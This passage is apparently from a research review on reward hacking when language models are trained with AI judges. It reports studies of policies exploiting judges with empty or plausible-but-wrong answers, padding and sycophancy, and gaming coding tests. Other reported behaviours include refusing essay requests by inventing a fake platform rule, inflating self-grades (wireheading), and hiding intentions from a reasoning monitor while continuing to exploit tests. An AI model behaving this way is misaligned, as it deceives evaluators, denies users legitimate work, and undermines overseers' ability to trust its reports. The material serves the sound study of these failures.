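Suppose 4% of the policy's answers follow pattern A, which the judge wrongly accepts 30% of the time, and 0.5% follow pattern B, which it wrongly accepts 90% of the time. Accepted A answers then make up 1.2% of all answers, and accepted B answers make up 0.45%. The policy should learn to exploit A first because it is rewarded for A more often, even though the judge is three times as likely to accept any given B answer.

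Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was trained to do maths with feedback from one of seven judges. The judges saw reference answers, and a program determined the true verdict by comparing final answers with the references. Without intervention, the model produced the 14 patterns under study in only 19 of about 175,000 answers, so the researchers added each pattern to 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples in a short preliminary stage of training.

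Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's false-positive rate alone would have correctly predicted that first pattern in six of those runs, and the policy's starting habits alone in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. For the first pattern to take hold in each run, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began.

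All 12 runs used hard problems. A likely reason is the training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation, which here used groups of eight answers and divided each answer's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the group, each accepted answer gets a boost of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of early answers on hard problems, which gives a boost of 1.9, and about 64% on easy ones, which gives 0.7. An empty answer that the judge accepts therefore gets a much larger boost when honest attempts mostly fail.

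Before training ten further runs, the researchers also recorded which exploit they expected to appear first and the period in which it would begin. They were right about both in nine runs. In the tenth, the judge accepted 30% of answers that used the predicted pattern, but it already accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers, so the pattern gave little advantage and the model learned a different one.

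Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the further runs, a second pattern had displaced the first by step 300, although its starting exposure was below 1.92. The judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first, which began to matter once most responses in each group used the first. The 1.92 threshold also wrongly predicted exploitation in one run with an unfamiliar judge. A bigger limitation is that the method covers only patterns listed in advance, and a larger policy may find others.

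### Length and flattery

Anyone reading the policy's output would spot an empty answer at once. Padding and flattery are less obvious, and most experiments use a model to check for them. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) asked people to check instead. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line of an everyday conversation. An AI judge of the same size scored each line on whether it had a similar meaning to what the person had really said and included the same information.

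The judge's scores rose throughout training. Two annotators then compared the model's lines with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. They preferred the original model's line 36.5% of the time, and never preferred a line from the model trained on the judge's scores. The trained model had become wordy and over-accommodating, with needless affirmations and irrelevant details. Presumably each extra detail was another chance to match something in the real reply. Letting the model reason before it answered raised its final score from about 1.4 to 1.8 out of 2, but made it much worse at predicting what people said.

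Reward models that learn from human preferences have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average answer from 142 to 341 tokens in a test of length bias. The rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, rose from 34% to 68% in a test of whether the model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees.

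### Wrong answers that look right

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) had judges assess solutions to school maths problems without seeing the known answers, which Wang used to establish whether each solution was correct. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

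The figures below are for a policy with half a billion parameters, before training and after 150 steps, with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Judge's size | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest judge did not make the policy worse, but by the end of training it accepted nearly half of the policy's wrong answers, up from 16%. Wang tried 12 combinations of policy and judge, and accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of them. In a control run that based rewards on the known answers instead of a judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy improved by 5.4 points, so the judges had limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy made no clear progress even with the known answers, so the judges can explain why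 it got worse but not why it failed to improve.

### Judges that reason

A judge that works through a solution step by step ought to catch an addition error, but Raychev and colleagues found that such judges usually trained policies that were worse at creative writing. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) initially seemed to find the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, but their policies' outputs cast doubt on that result.

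Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights and written reasoning anyone can inspect. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Some, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave only a score. Others, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers used the smaller judges to train policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts. No people rated any of the answers.

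With the score-only judges, most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their gold scores collapsed. With a larger judge, gold scores peaked higher and collapsed later, but even the largest judge did not prevent the collapse. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the largest judge, and none stopped the hacking.

Gold scores kept rising for models trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Better agreement with the gold judge does not explain the rise, because on ordinary answers the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with it slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge did (85.9 against 87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement).

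Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the smaller of these two judges. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, the policy refused, claiming that a platform rule prohibited it from writing essays. It then invented the rule's text and praised its own refusal as correct. The gold judge treated the rule as real and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the answers they read. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about the strategy, without success.

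The trick also worked on a judge not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the policy scored 89.6%, above Google's Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts, but another version of the policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, reached 86.2% on those, within a point of o3. This version added requirements that the user had never made and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the requirements as genuine. Policies trained from the other two starting models did not do as well on the benchmark, so a policy will not always find an exploit this effective.

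Imitating the gold judge's reasoning was essential. When Liu and colleagues left out that stage, policies exploited the reasoning judges in the usual way, and the policies' gold scores fell. Gold scores were also lower for policies trained with judges that had imitated reasoning of only about 40 or 200 tokens, instead of nearly 1,000. Giving the largest score-only judge rubrics written by the gold judge raised its agreement from 87.8 to 89.7 but did not stop the hacking. One explanation is that a judge trained to reason like the gold judge also acquires its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool one will fool both.

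This may also explain the disagreement with Raychev and colleagues, whose gold judge gave only a verdict. In both experiments, the judge that worked more like the gold judge produced higher gold scores. Neither experiment used human readers, so neither can show which kind of judge produces better writing.

### Whether a stronger judge helps

Simonds, Lopez and colleagues are more optimistic about strong judges in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025). They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a number puzzle, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge (the next section covers self-judging). The model in training found exploits under three of the four judging prompts they tried. Only the most explicit prompt gave results as good as training with a program that checked the answers.

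They then trained another 7-billion-parameter model on calculus problems, with GPT-4o judging its solutions. The model's score on problems from a university integration contest, partly marked by hand, rose from 50% to 67%, although GPT-4o itself scores only 42%. The wording of the prompt mattered much less with GPT-4o, and its verdicts remained consistent with the mathematics.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4o saw only the final answer, so the policy had no room for invented rules or self-praise. An integral is also much easier to check than to find, which is not true of an essay. Simonds and colleagues also stopped their run early because of its cost, while the policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment needed at least 700 steps before their scores rose sharply. GPT-4o can be fooled on other tasks, since it accepted one of Zhao and colleagues' empty answers on more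 than half of the school arithmetic problems. The calculus result is good evidence that a strong judge can resist exploitation over a limited run on short answers that are easy to check. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether, as models improve, policies' ability to exploit judges will grow faster than judges' ability to detect it.

Larger judges seem to accept fewer plausible mistakes in maths, at least within one family of models. Late in Wang's runs with the half-billion-parameter policy, the Qwen judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters accepted 99%, 86% and 47% of wrong answers. The choice of family mattered about as much. Two judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters from other developers accepted 89% and 76%. In both of Wang's planned comparisons, the policy that was further below its judge in ability learned to fool the judge sooner, contrary to the common assumption that a wider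 gap makes a judge safer. However, 12 combinations are too few to settle the question.

A judge model's size is a poor guide to whether it will accept empty answers. Zhao and colleagues found that among Qwen2.5 models accurate enough to be useful, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters were the hardest to fool, and the false-positive rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, a half-billion-parameter model built for checking answers accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B, a general model released in 2026, rejected nearly all of them but accepted a single punctuation mark on 85% of problems. Another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%. A developer would have to test each judge to find out which empty answers it accepts.

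### Searching for a judge's errors and repairing them

If developers know what an exploit looks like, they can train the judge to reject it. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers written by GPT-4o-mini, cut each to its opening sentence, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average, and agreed with the human markers as well as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. Training on them alone reduced the acceptance rate from 12.6%, for the general model that both judges started from, to 1.1%. The fragments mainly helped with the worst cases, cutting the highest acceptance rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

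Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, look for reward model errors that nobody has identified yet. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy that has learned to write good answers. At each step the policy proposes several likely next tokens, and the search favours the one the reward model scores lowest. This should produce a good answer with an undeservedly low score. To find bad answers with high scores, the method uses a policy trained on flipped preferences and favours the tokens the reward model scores highest.

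The researchers did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, about 2,100 pairs in one dataset of human preferences and 3,800 in another. They kept the new answers that the reward model ranked wrongly, added them to the data with the correct ranking and retrained the reward model. On average, the retrained model lost less accuracy than the original when a language model padded the test answers or misspelled the harmful words in them. Its accuracy on unaltered answers stayed about the same.

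REFORM's labels, though, rest on the assumption that a policy trained to write good answers will still do so when the search pushes it towards low-scoring words, but it may not. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked whether the new answers were still as good or bad as intended, but no people did. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the discovered answers in future.

Adversarial Reward Auditing, Beigi and colleagues' method, leaves the reward model as it is and adds a second model to watch for exploits. One model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. Another, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activity and learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuinely good answers, while the Hacker learns to evade it. Developers then freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on an adjusted reward,

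$$R_{\text{adjusted}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severe the adjustment is. On a test set of high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With $\gamma$ at 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward and one rated 0.21 keeps 4%.

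To see whether the Auditor was necessary, Beigi and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers and used it without an Auditor. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows, with GPT-4 deciding which programs had gamed their tests instead of solving the problem:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
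| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining removed much of the problem but lowered the policy's helpfulness score from 79.2 to 70.4. The score with the Auditor was 78.6. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually learn to evade.

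The Auditor worked less well on exploits unlike those it had learned from. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut answer length from 347 tokens to 178, but reduced gaming of coding tests only from 61% to 48%. The method also needs access to the reward model's internal activity, which a developer renting a judge from another company would not have. The Auditor's examples of genuine answers come from the original preference data, so it may not catch errors the human raters made.

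## When the model judges itself or the judge changes along with it

When one model both writes and judges the answers, or a separate judge keeps learning from the policy's output, training may make the judge's mistakes worse.

### How a closed loop reinforces an error

Suppose a model slightly overrates answers that end with a confident summary. It writes several answers to each prompt, scores them, and trains to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. Answers with summaries win a little more often than they should, so the next version of the model writes more of them. A fixed judge with the same bias would also have this effect, but here the next version also does the judging, and the training that made summaries more common may have raised the scores it gives them. Those scores then train the following version to write summaries even more often.

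The link between writing and judging is clearest when the score comes straight from the model's own probabilities. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use a score of this kind for models too small to judge reliably when prompted. It measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ the starting one. In this example, answers A and B are equally good, but by chance A is now 5% more likely than at the start, while B is unchanged. A scores 0.05 and B scores 0, so the model labels A as better. Training on that label might make A 1.5 times as likely as at the start and B 0.8 times as likely. The scores would then be 0.41 and -0.22, so the difference would have grown from 0.05 to 0.63, although the training used no new information about either answer.

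A judge that reads an answer and writes a verdict depends less directly on the policy, even when both use the same weights. Training the model to write better answers could leave its verdicts unchanged or improve them. A separate judge that learns from its own verdicts can create the same loop.

### The first self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) hoped that a model's writing and judging would improve together. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes their method as the first widely noted, genuinely recursive training loop, and as the origin of the typical failure of such loops.

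The researchers, at Meta and New York University, started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. People supplied 3,200 example answers, and human rankings of other answers yielded 1,630 examples of good judging. The model then supplied its own rewards by writing four answers to each new prompt and scoring each answer out of 5, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair for DPO. The researchers did this twice, which gave three versions of the model.

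| Version | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on human examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

GPT-4's judgements determined the win rates. The researchers themselves also compared answers to 50 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer, and found the same order of improvement.

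The agreement figures suggest that the judge got better at rating answers written by people, but they don't show how well the last version judged its own answers, which were more than twice as long as the first version's. Some of the rise in win rate may also come from GPT-4's tendency to rate longer answers higher. Gains were smaller in maths, coding and reasoning than in other subjects. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether reward hacking could happen in their set-up.

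### What later versions found

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also from Meta, reports that choosing the highest-scoring answer each time leads to a "length explosion", because the judge favours long answers. To prevent this, the researchers had the system treat answers that score close to the best one as tied and pick the shortest. If scores range from 2 to 5 and the tolerance is 10% of that range, every answer above 4.7 ties for first place.

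They also tried to train the judge, by having the same model compare pairs of its own verdicts and learn from the ones it preferred. Like the judge, this "meta-judge" was biased towards length, so the researchers had to filter long verdicts as well. Even so, over four rounds an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length rule but no meta-judge reached 35.5%. GPT-4 again decided the winners, and the researchers trained the model's judging in only the first two rounds.

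Weaker models can get worse when they reward themselves. *CREAM* tested self-rewarding on five benchmarks of science, common sense and arithmetic, scored against known answers. The older Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 49.4% to 48.0% after one round and 40.1% after two. The same model reached 59.4% when an outside reward model, helped by the benchmarks' correct labels, replaced the self-reward. The stronger Llama 3 barely changed under self-rewarding, from 80.2% to 80.7%.

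*CREAM* attributes the decline to accumulated bias. The model must pick a winner even when two answers are equally good, and it then trains on that choice as if the choice were certainly right. *CREAM* has the previous version of the model rank the same answers, and treats the choices as less certain when the two rankings disagree. This raised the final scores to 50.5% for Llama 2 and 83.4% for Llama 3. Without this change, the rankings from successive versions of Llama 3 were weakly negatively correlated (-0.22 after the first round). That looks more like unstable labels than one error growing steadily. Comparing versions also would not catch an error that both of them make.

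The answer pairs used in self-rewarding can also become too similar to teach the model much. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers in each round. The gap between their scores shrank ninefold over four rounds. DPO learns from the contrast within each pair, so when the two answers are nearly alike, the push towards one and away from the other almost cancels out. The researchers took more of the rejected answers from the original model, and some of the preferred ones from a version trained one step ahead. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 29.4% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

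*SeRL* (2025) describes a similar ceiling in maths. Its reward is based on a majority vote: the model answers a question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Training can make a single attempt as accurate as the vote, but further progress requires the vote to improve. For models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the accuracy of a vote among 16 answers did not keep rising with more rounds.

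*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a more favourable theory, in which the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer, so training on it makes the model more consistent with itself. This improves accuracy only where the model's most likely answers are already right.

### More convincing errors

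Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a model's judgements of its own answers can differ from the truth. The main experiment used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on school maths problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without seeing the correct answers. It was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new problems, using the known answers only to check the results. When answering, the model had to use a fixed format with its usual reasoning switched off, which kept its accuracy low.

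The judge's pass rate is the share of all answers that it accepts. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, TPR the judge's true-positive rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and FPR its false-positive rate, then

$$\text{pass rate} = a \times \text{TPR} + (1-a)\times \text{FPR}$$

The judge–truth gap is the pass rate minus $a$. Before training, the policy got 20.9% of problems right, and the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones. The pass rate was therefore

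$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 \approx 0.716$$

Out of 1,000 answers, the judge accepted about 201 correct ones and 515 wrong ones. The gap was already 0.51 before any training.

After two rounds, the pass rate was 0.938 and accuracy was 0.202, averaged over three runs, so the gap between them had grown to about 0.74. Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 92% of the wrong ones. In runs of five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

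The wrong answers that fooled the judge after training were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before, so a preference for length does not explain the result. They were tidy but contained arithmetic mistakes. Zhou also froze the original judge and gave it the trained policy's wrong answers from a smaller test set. It accepted 89% of them, up from 65% before training. Most of the change must therefore have come from the answers, and little or none from the judge becoming more lenient. This resembles exploitation of a fixed judge, and it doesn't show that a judge's own bias grows from round to round.

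In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and the DPO training method but rewarded answers that matched the known ones. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap changed by less than 0.01. Rewarding answers the judge approved instead raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. The problem therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO alone.

### Whether other judges catch the errors

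The trained policy's mistakes also fooled judges that were not used in its training. The figures below come from the run with the smallest effect.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

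Zhou calls this a shared blind spot. The evidence is strong for Gemma and the larger Qwen models but weaker for Llama, whose false-positive rate rose by only 9 points. Llama became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but about half of that decline came from rejecting more correct answers. A panel that required Qwen, Gemma and Llama all to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers (the section "Whether several AI judges can correct one another" explains why).

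The effect also doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of five runs. Accuracy stayed near 24%. The other two runs showed no significant inflation, so the outcome with this model depended partly on chance.

### When the gap can be large

A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so the gap cannot exceed $1-a$. The gap can reach 0.80 for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 0.10 for one that is right 90% of the time. Zhou uses the policy's accuracy before training to predict the largest gap that training could produce.

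| Task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap at that accuracy | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, reasoning off (4B) | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| School maths, reasoning off (8B) | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Altered school maths, reasoning on (4B) | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Factual questions (4B) | 0.893 | 0.107 | -0.041 |

The prediction assumes that training leaves accuracy unchanged, as it roughly did here. It can fail when training makes the policy worse. In one of Wang's runs with a separate judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 9% and the gap reached 0.91, above the maximum of 0.67 predicted from the starting accuracy.

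The third row shows an important limit on Zhou's main result. When the same small model reasoned normally, the gap was only about 0.09, in a single run. The gap was smaller mostly because the policy made fewer mistakes. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, so it remained poor at detecting errors.

Harder tasks can produce a large gap even when reasoning is unrestricted. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, reasoning normally, and then judge them itself. The gap was 0.20 for a program picked at random and 0.59 for the one the judge scored highest of the 16, while the share that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. No weights changed. The model was small by 2026 standards, but a larger one could face the same problem on work that is difficult for it.

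### Making the judge answer first

Zhou instructed the judge to solve each problem independently and reject the policy's answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and counted the policy's answer as right only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% on a test of 128 problems, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. With a Llama judge, the rate was 3.5%.

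The reason is fairly simple. A judge that truly works independently will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate,

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - \text{the judge's accuracy when solving the problems}$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it couldn't see the policy's answer, so the limit was about 7%. A false-positive rate of 71.9% shows that the policy's answer was influencing the verdict, regardless of the instructions. The successful method both made the judge commit to an answer first and replaced its score with a strict comparison, and the experiment does not fully separate the effects of these two changes.

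Zhou also used independent solutions as the training reward, this time hiding the policy's answer from the judge altogether. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the method prevented reward hacking without making the policy better at maths.

The conditions favoured this remedy. Qwen3-4B got about 21% of the test problems right as the policy, with its reasoning switched off, and 93% as a judge solving them for itself. In ordinary self-training, the judge would have no such advantage and might repeat many of the policy's mistakes. Zhou acknowledges that the method needs the judge's errors to be largely independent of the policy's. The method also needs a judge that can solve the task. On the coding problems, answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59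 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Finally, the method needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most advice.

### Models that inflate their own grades

In Zhou's experiment, the policy got more reward by writing answers the judge would accept. A model whose reward is its own grade has an easier option, which is to give itself full marks. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

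In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) set out the incentive formally. If grades run from 0 to 1 and honest work earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1, then a model that gives itself the top grade always earns at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more. A model that can expect 0.6 from honest work gains 0.4 by giving itself a perfect score, however bad its answer.

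They tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: sorting film reviews into positive and negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. In one condition, the model's reward was the grade it gave its own answer. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward was based on the known answer or a reference summary. In a third, the model received this outside reward and gave no grades.

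On summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon gave itself an average grade of about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. The model trained only on the outside reward had a true score of about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded true scores by 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they did not. Some of each gap reflects the scale, because the true score measured word overlap with a reference summary, which can be low even for a good summary. Comparing the two conditions removes much of this problem and suggests that control over the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation.

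Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task and exploit the reward at the same time.

Most self-rewarding methods are less exposed to this trick. They use grades to choose between answers, so adding a point to every grade changes nothing, and they do not directly reward the model for giving a high grade. Keeping grades out of the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate them, but Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still do so for other reasons, such as to influence whether developers release it. They did not test this.

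### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training, a related family of methods, rewards a model for giving similar answers when a prompt changes or when it answers the same prompt several times. Like *CREAM*, it treats agreement as a sign of reliability. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how it affects a model that already has a fault.

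The researchers trained 108 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults. Some sycophantically confirmed users' wrong sums, some exploited flawed tests, some gave harmful advice well beyond the topic on which they had learned to give it (emergent misalignment), and some relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured each fault again.

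Emergent misalignment decreased in 72% of consistency training runs, and exploitation of tests decreased in 63%. Sycophancy decreased in only 25% and usually got worse. Reliance on misleading patterns rose as often as it fell. Africa and Mani suggest that the training weakens faults that vary from answer to answer and strengthens those that stay the same. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of agreement and praise, while attempts to exploit tests varied widely.

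Sycophancy increased when an outside reward model chose among answers, but not when the models were trained on their own single best guess, with no scoring or selection. So the problem isn't confined to models that judge themselves, and a separate judge offers little protection if it also scores agreeable answers higher.

The faults were artificial, and language models did much of the measuring. The experiment's self-rewarding method was also simpler than Yuan and colleagues', because it scored one answer instead of comparing several. On average, sycophancy rose by 19.8 percentage points in Llama models without ordinary instruction training, but fell by 0.2 points in those that had already had it. Developers usually apply self-rewarding methods to models that have had such training, so the larger figure probably overstates the risk in practice.

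### Whether the judge should change with the policy

Updating the judge on new training data may help it keep up with distribution shift. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in maths with two small policies and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that could see the correct answer.

At each step, their system used a program to find one of the policy's answers that matched the known result. A language model then rewrote that answer to reach a wrong result, and the program checked that the new result was wrong. The reward model learned to score the original above the rewrite. The program was a good source of positive examples because 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, although it missed 37% of correct answers, often because they used an unfamiliar format.

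The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| Checking program alone | 57.5% | 42.2% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps while its accuracy collapsed. With the updated one, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. The reward model's accuracy on a separate test stayed close to 90%. Updating the reward model seems to have closed the loopholes this policy was finding without making it a better judge in general.

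*Cooper* is good evidence for updating a judge with information from outside the loop, but it doesn't show that a judge can correct itself, because known answers determined every update. On these tasks, the updated judge also added only about half a percentage point to what the checking program achieved with the answer key alone.

Without outside feedback, the policy and the judge can settle on the same shortcut. If both come to treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness, their agreement will look like progress, and each update will reinforce it. Wang and colleagues' survey cites an experiment called URPO, which combined the policy and reward model in one network. Rewards generated only by the model itself often failed to produce a reliable judge, and the survey concludes that such a system still needs human preference data.

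The survey presents adversarial updates, which train the judge on answers that exploit it, as more promising. One such method, APO, alternates between improving the policy and improving the reward model against it, without new human labels at every step. This pushes the judge to change, which simple self-agreement does not. But the system still needs a way to identify exploits, and if it relies on the judge or on assumptions about the policy, an error they share can persist.

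A policy may also respond to better oversight by hiding its behaviour. The survey describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a coding model's written reasoning and caught it exploiting tests. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning but kept exploiting the tests. A policy could respond to an updated judge in the same way, and a fall in detected exploits would then be misleading.

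According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the most consequential open question in this area is whether training a judge on its own output escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere. *Cooper* compared a fixed judge with one updated from known answers, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* compared an untrained judge with one trained on its own verdicts. A direct test would update the same judge both ways, against the same policy, and test the results on held-out answers. Developers would also need to know how much outside information is enough. The section "Checks other than fresh human ratings" covers an experiment that used only 1% known answers.

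## Whether several AI judges can correct one another

Adding more judges can compensate for one judge's blind spots if their mistakes are independent, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. If nine judges were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. By the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the jury grows, if its members are independent and better than chance. Training adds to the problem of shared mistakes because it rewards a policy for finding answers that several judges overrate at once.

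### A worked case

Suppose three judges assess wrong answers to maths problems. Each judge accepts a plausible wrong answer with probability 0.9 and an implausible one with probability 0.1. If half the wrong answers are plausible, each judge accepts half of them overall. Someone who knew only that figure might assume independence and expect all three judges to accept a wrong answer 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the time. The true figure is

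$$\tfrac12 \times 0.9^3 + \tfrac12 \times 0.1^3 = 0.365$$

The judges' mistakes coincide because plausibility sways all three, even though the judges do not influence one another. If the policy learns to write only plausible errors, the figure rises to 0.9³, or 73%, even with the same judges.

| Wrong answers accepted by | One judge | A majority of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
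| Judges swayed by plausibility, half the errors plausible | 50% | 50% | 36.5% |
| The same judges, all errors plausible | 90% | 97% | 73% |

A majority vote of three judges is no better than a single judge at the start of training and worse at the end. Requiring all three to agree helps, but it also rejects more correct answers. If each judge independently accepts 95% of correct answers, a unanimous vote accepts only 86%.

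Zhou proves a general version. Let $s$ be the plausibility of a wrong answer and $q_i(s)$ the probability that judge $i$ accepts it. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

$$\mathbb{E}[q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[q_1(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_2(s)]\;\mathbb{E}[q_3(s)]$$

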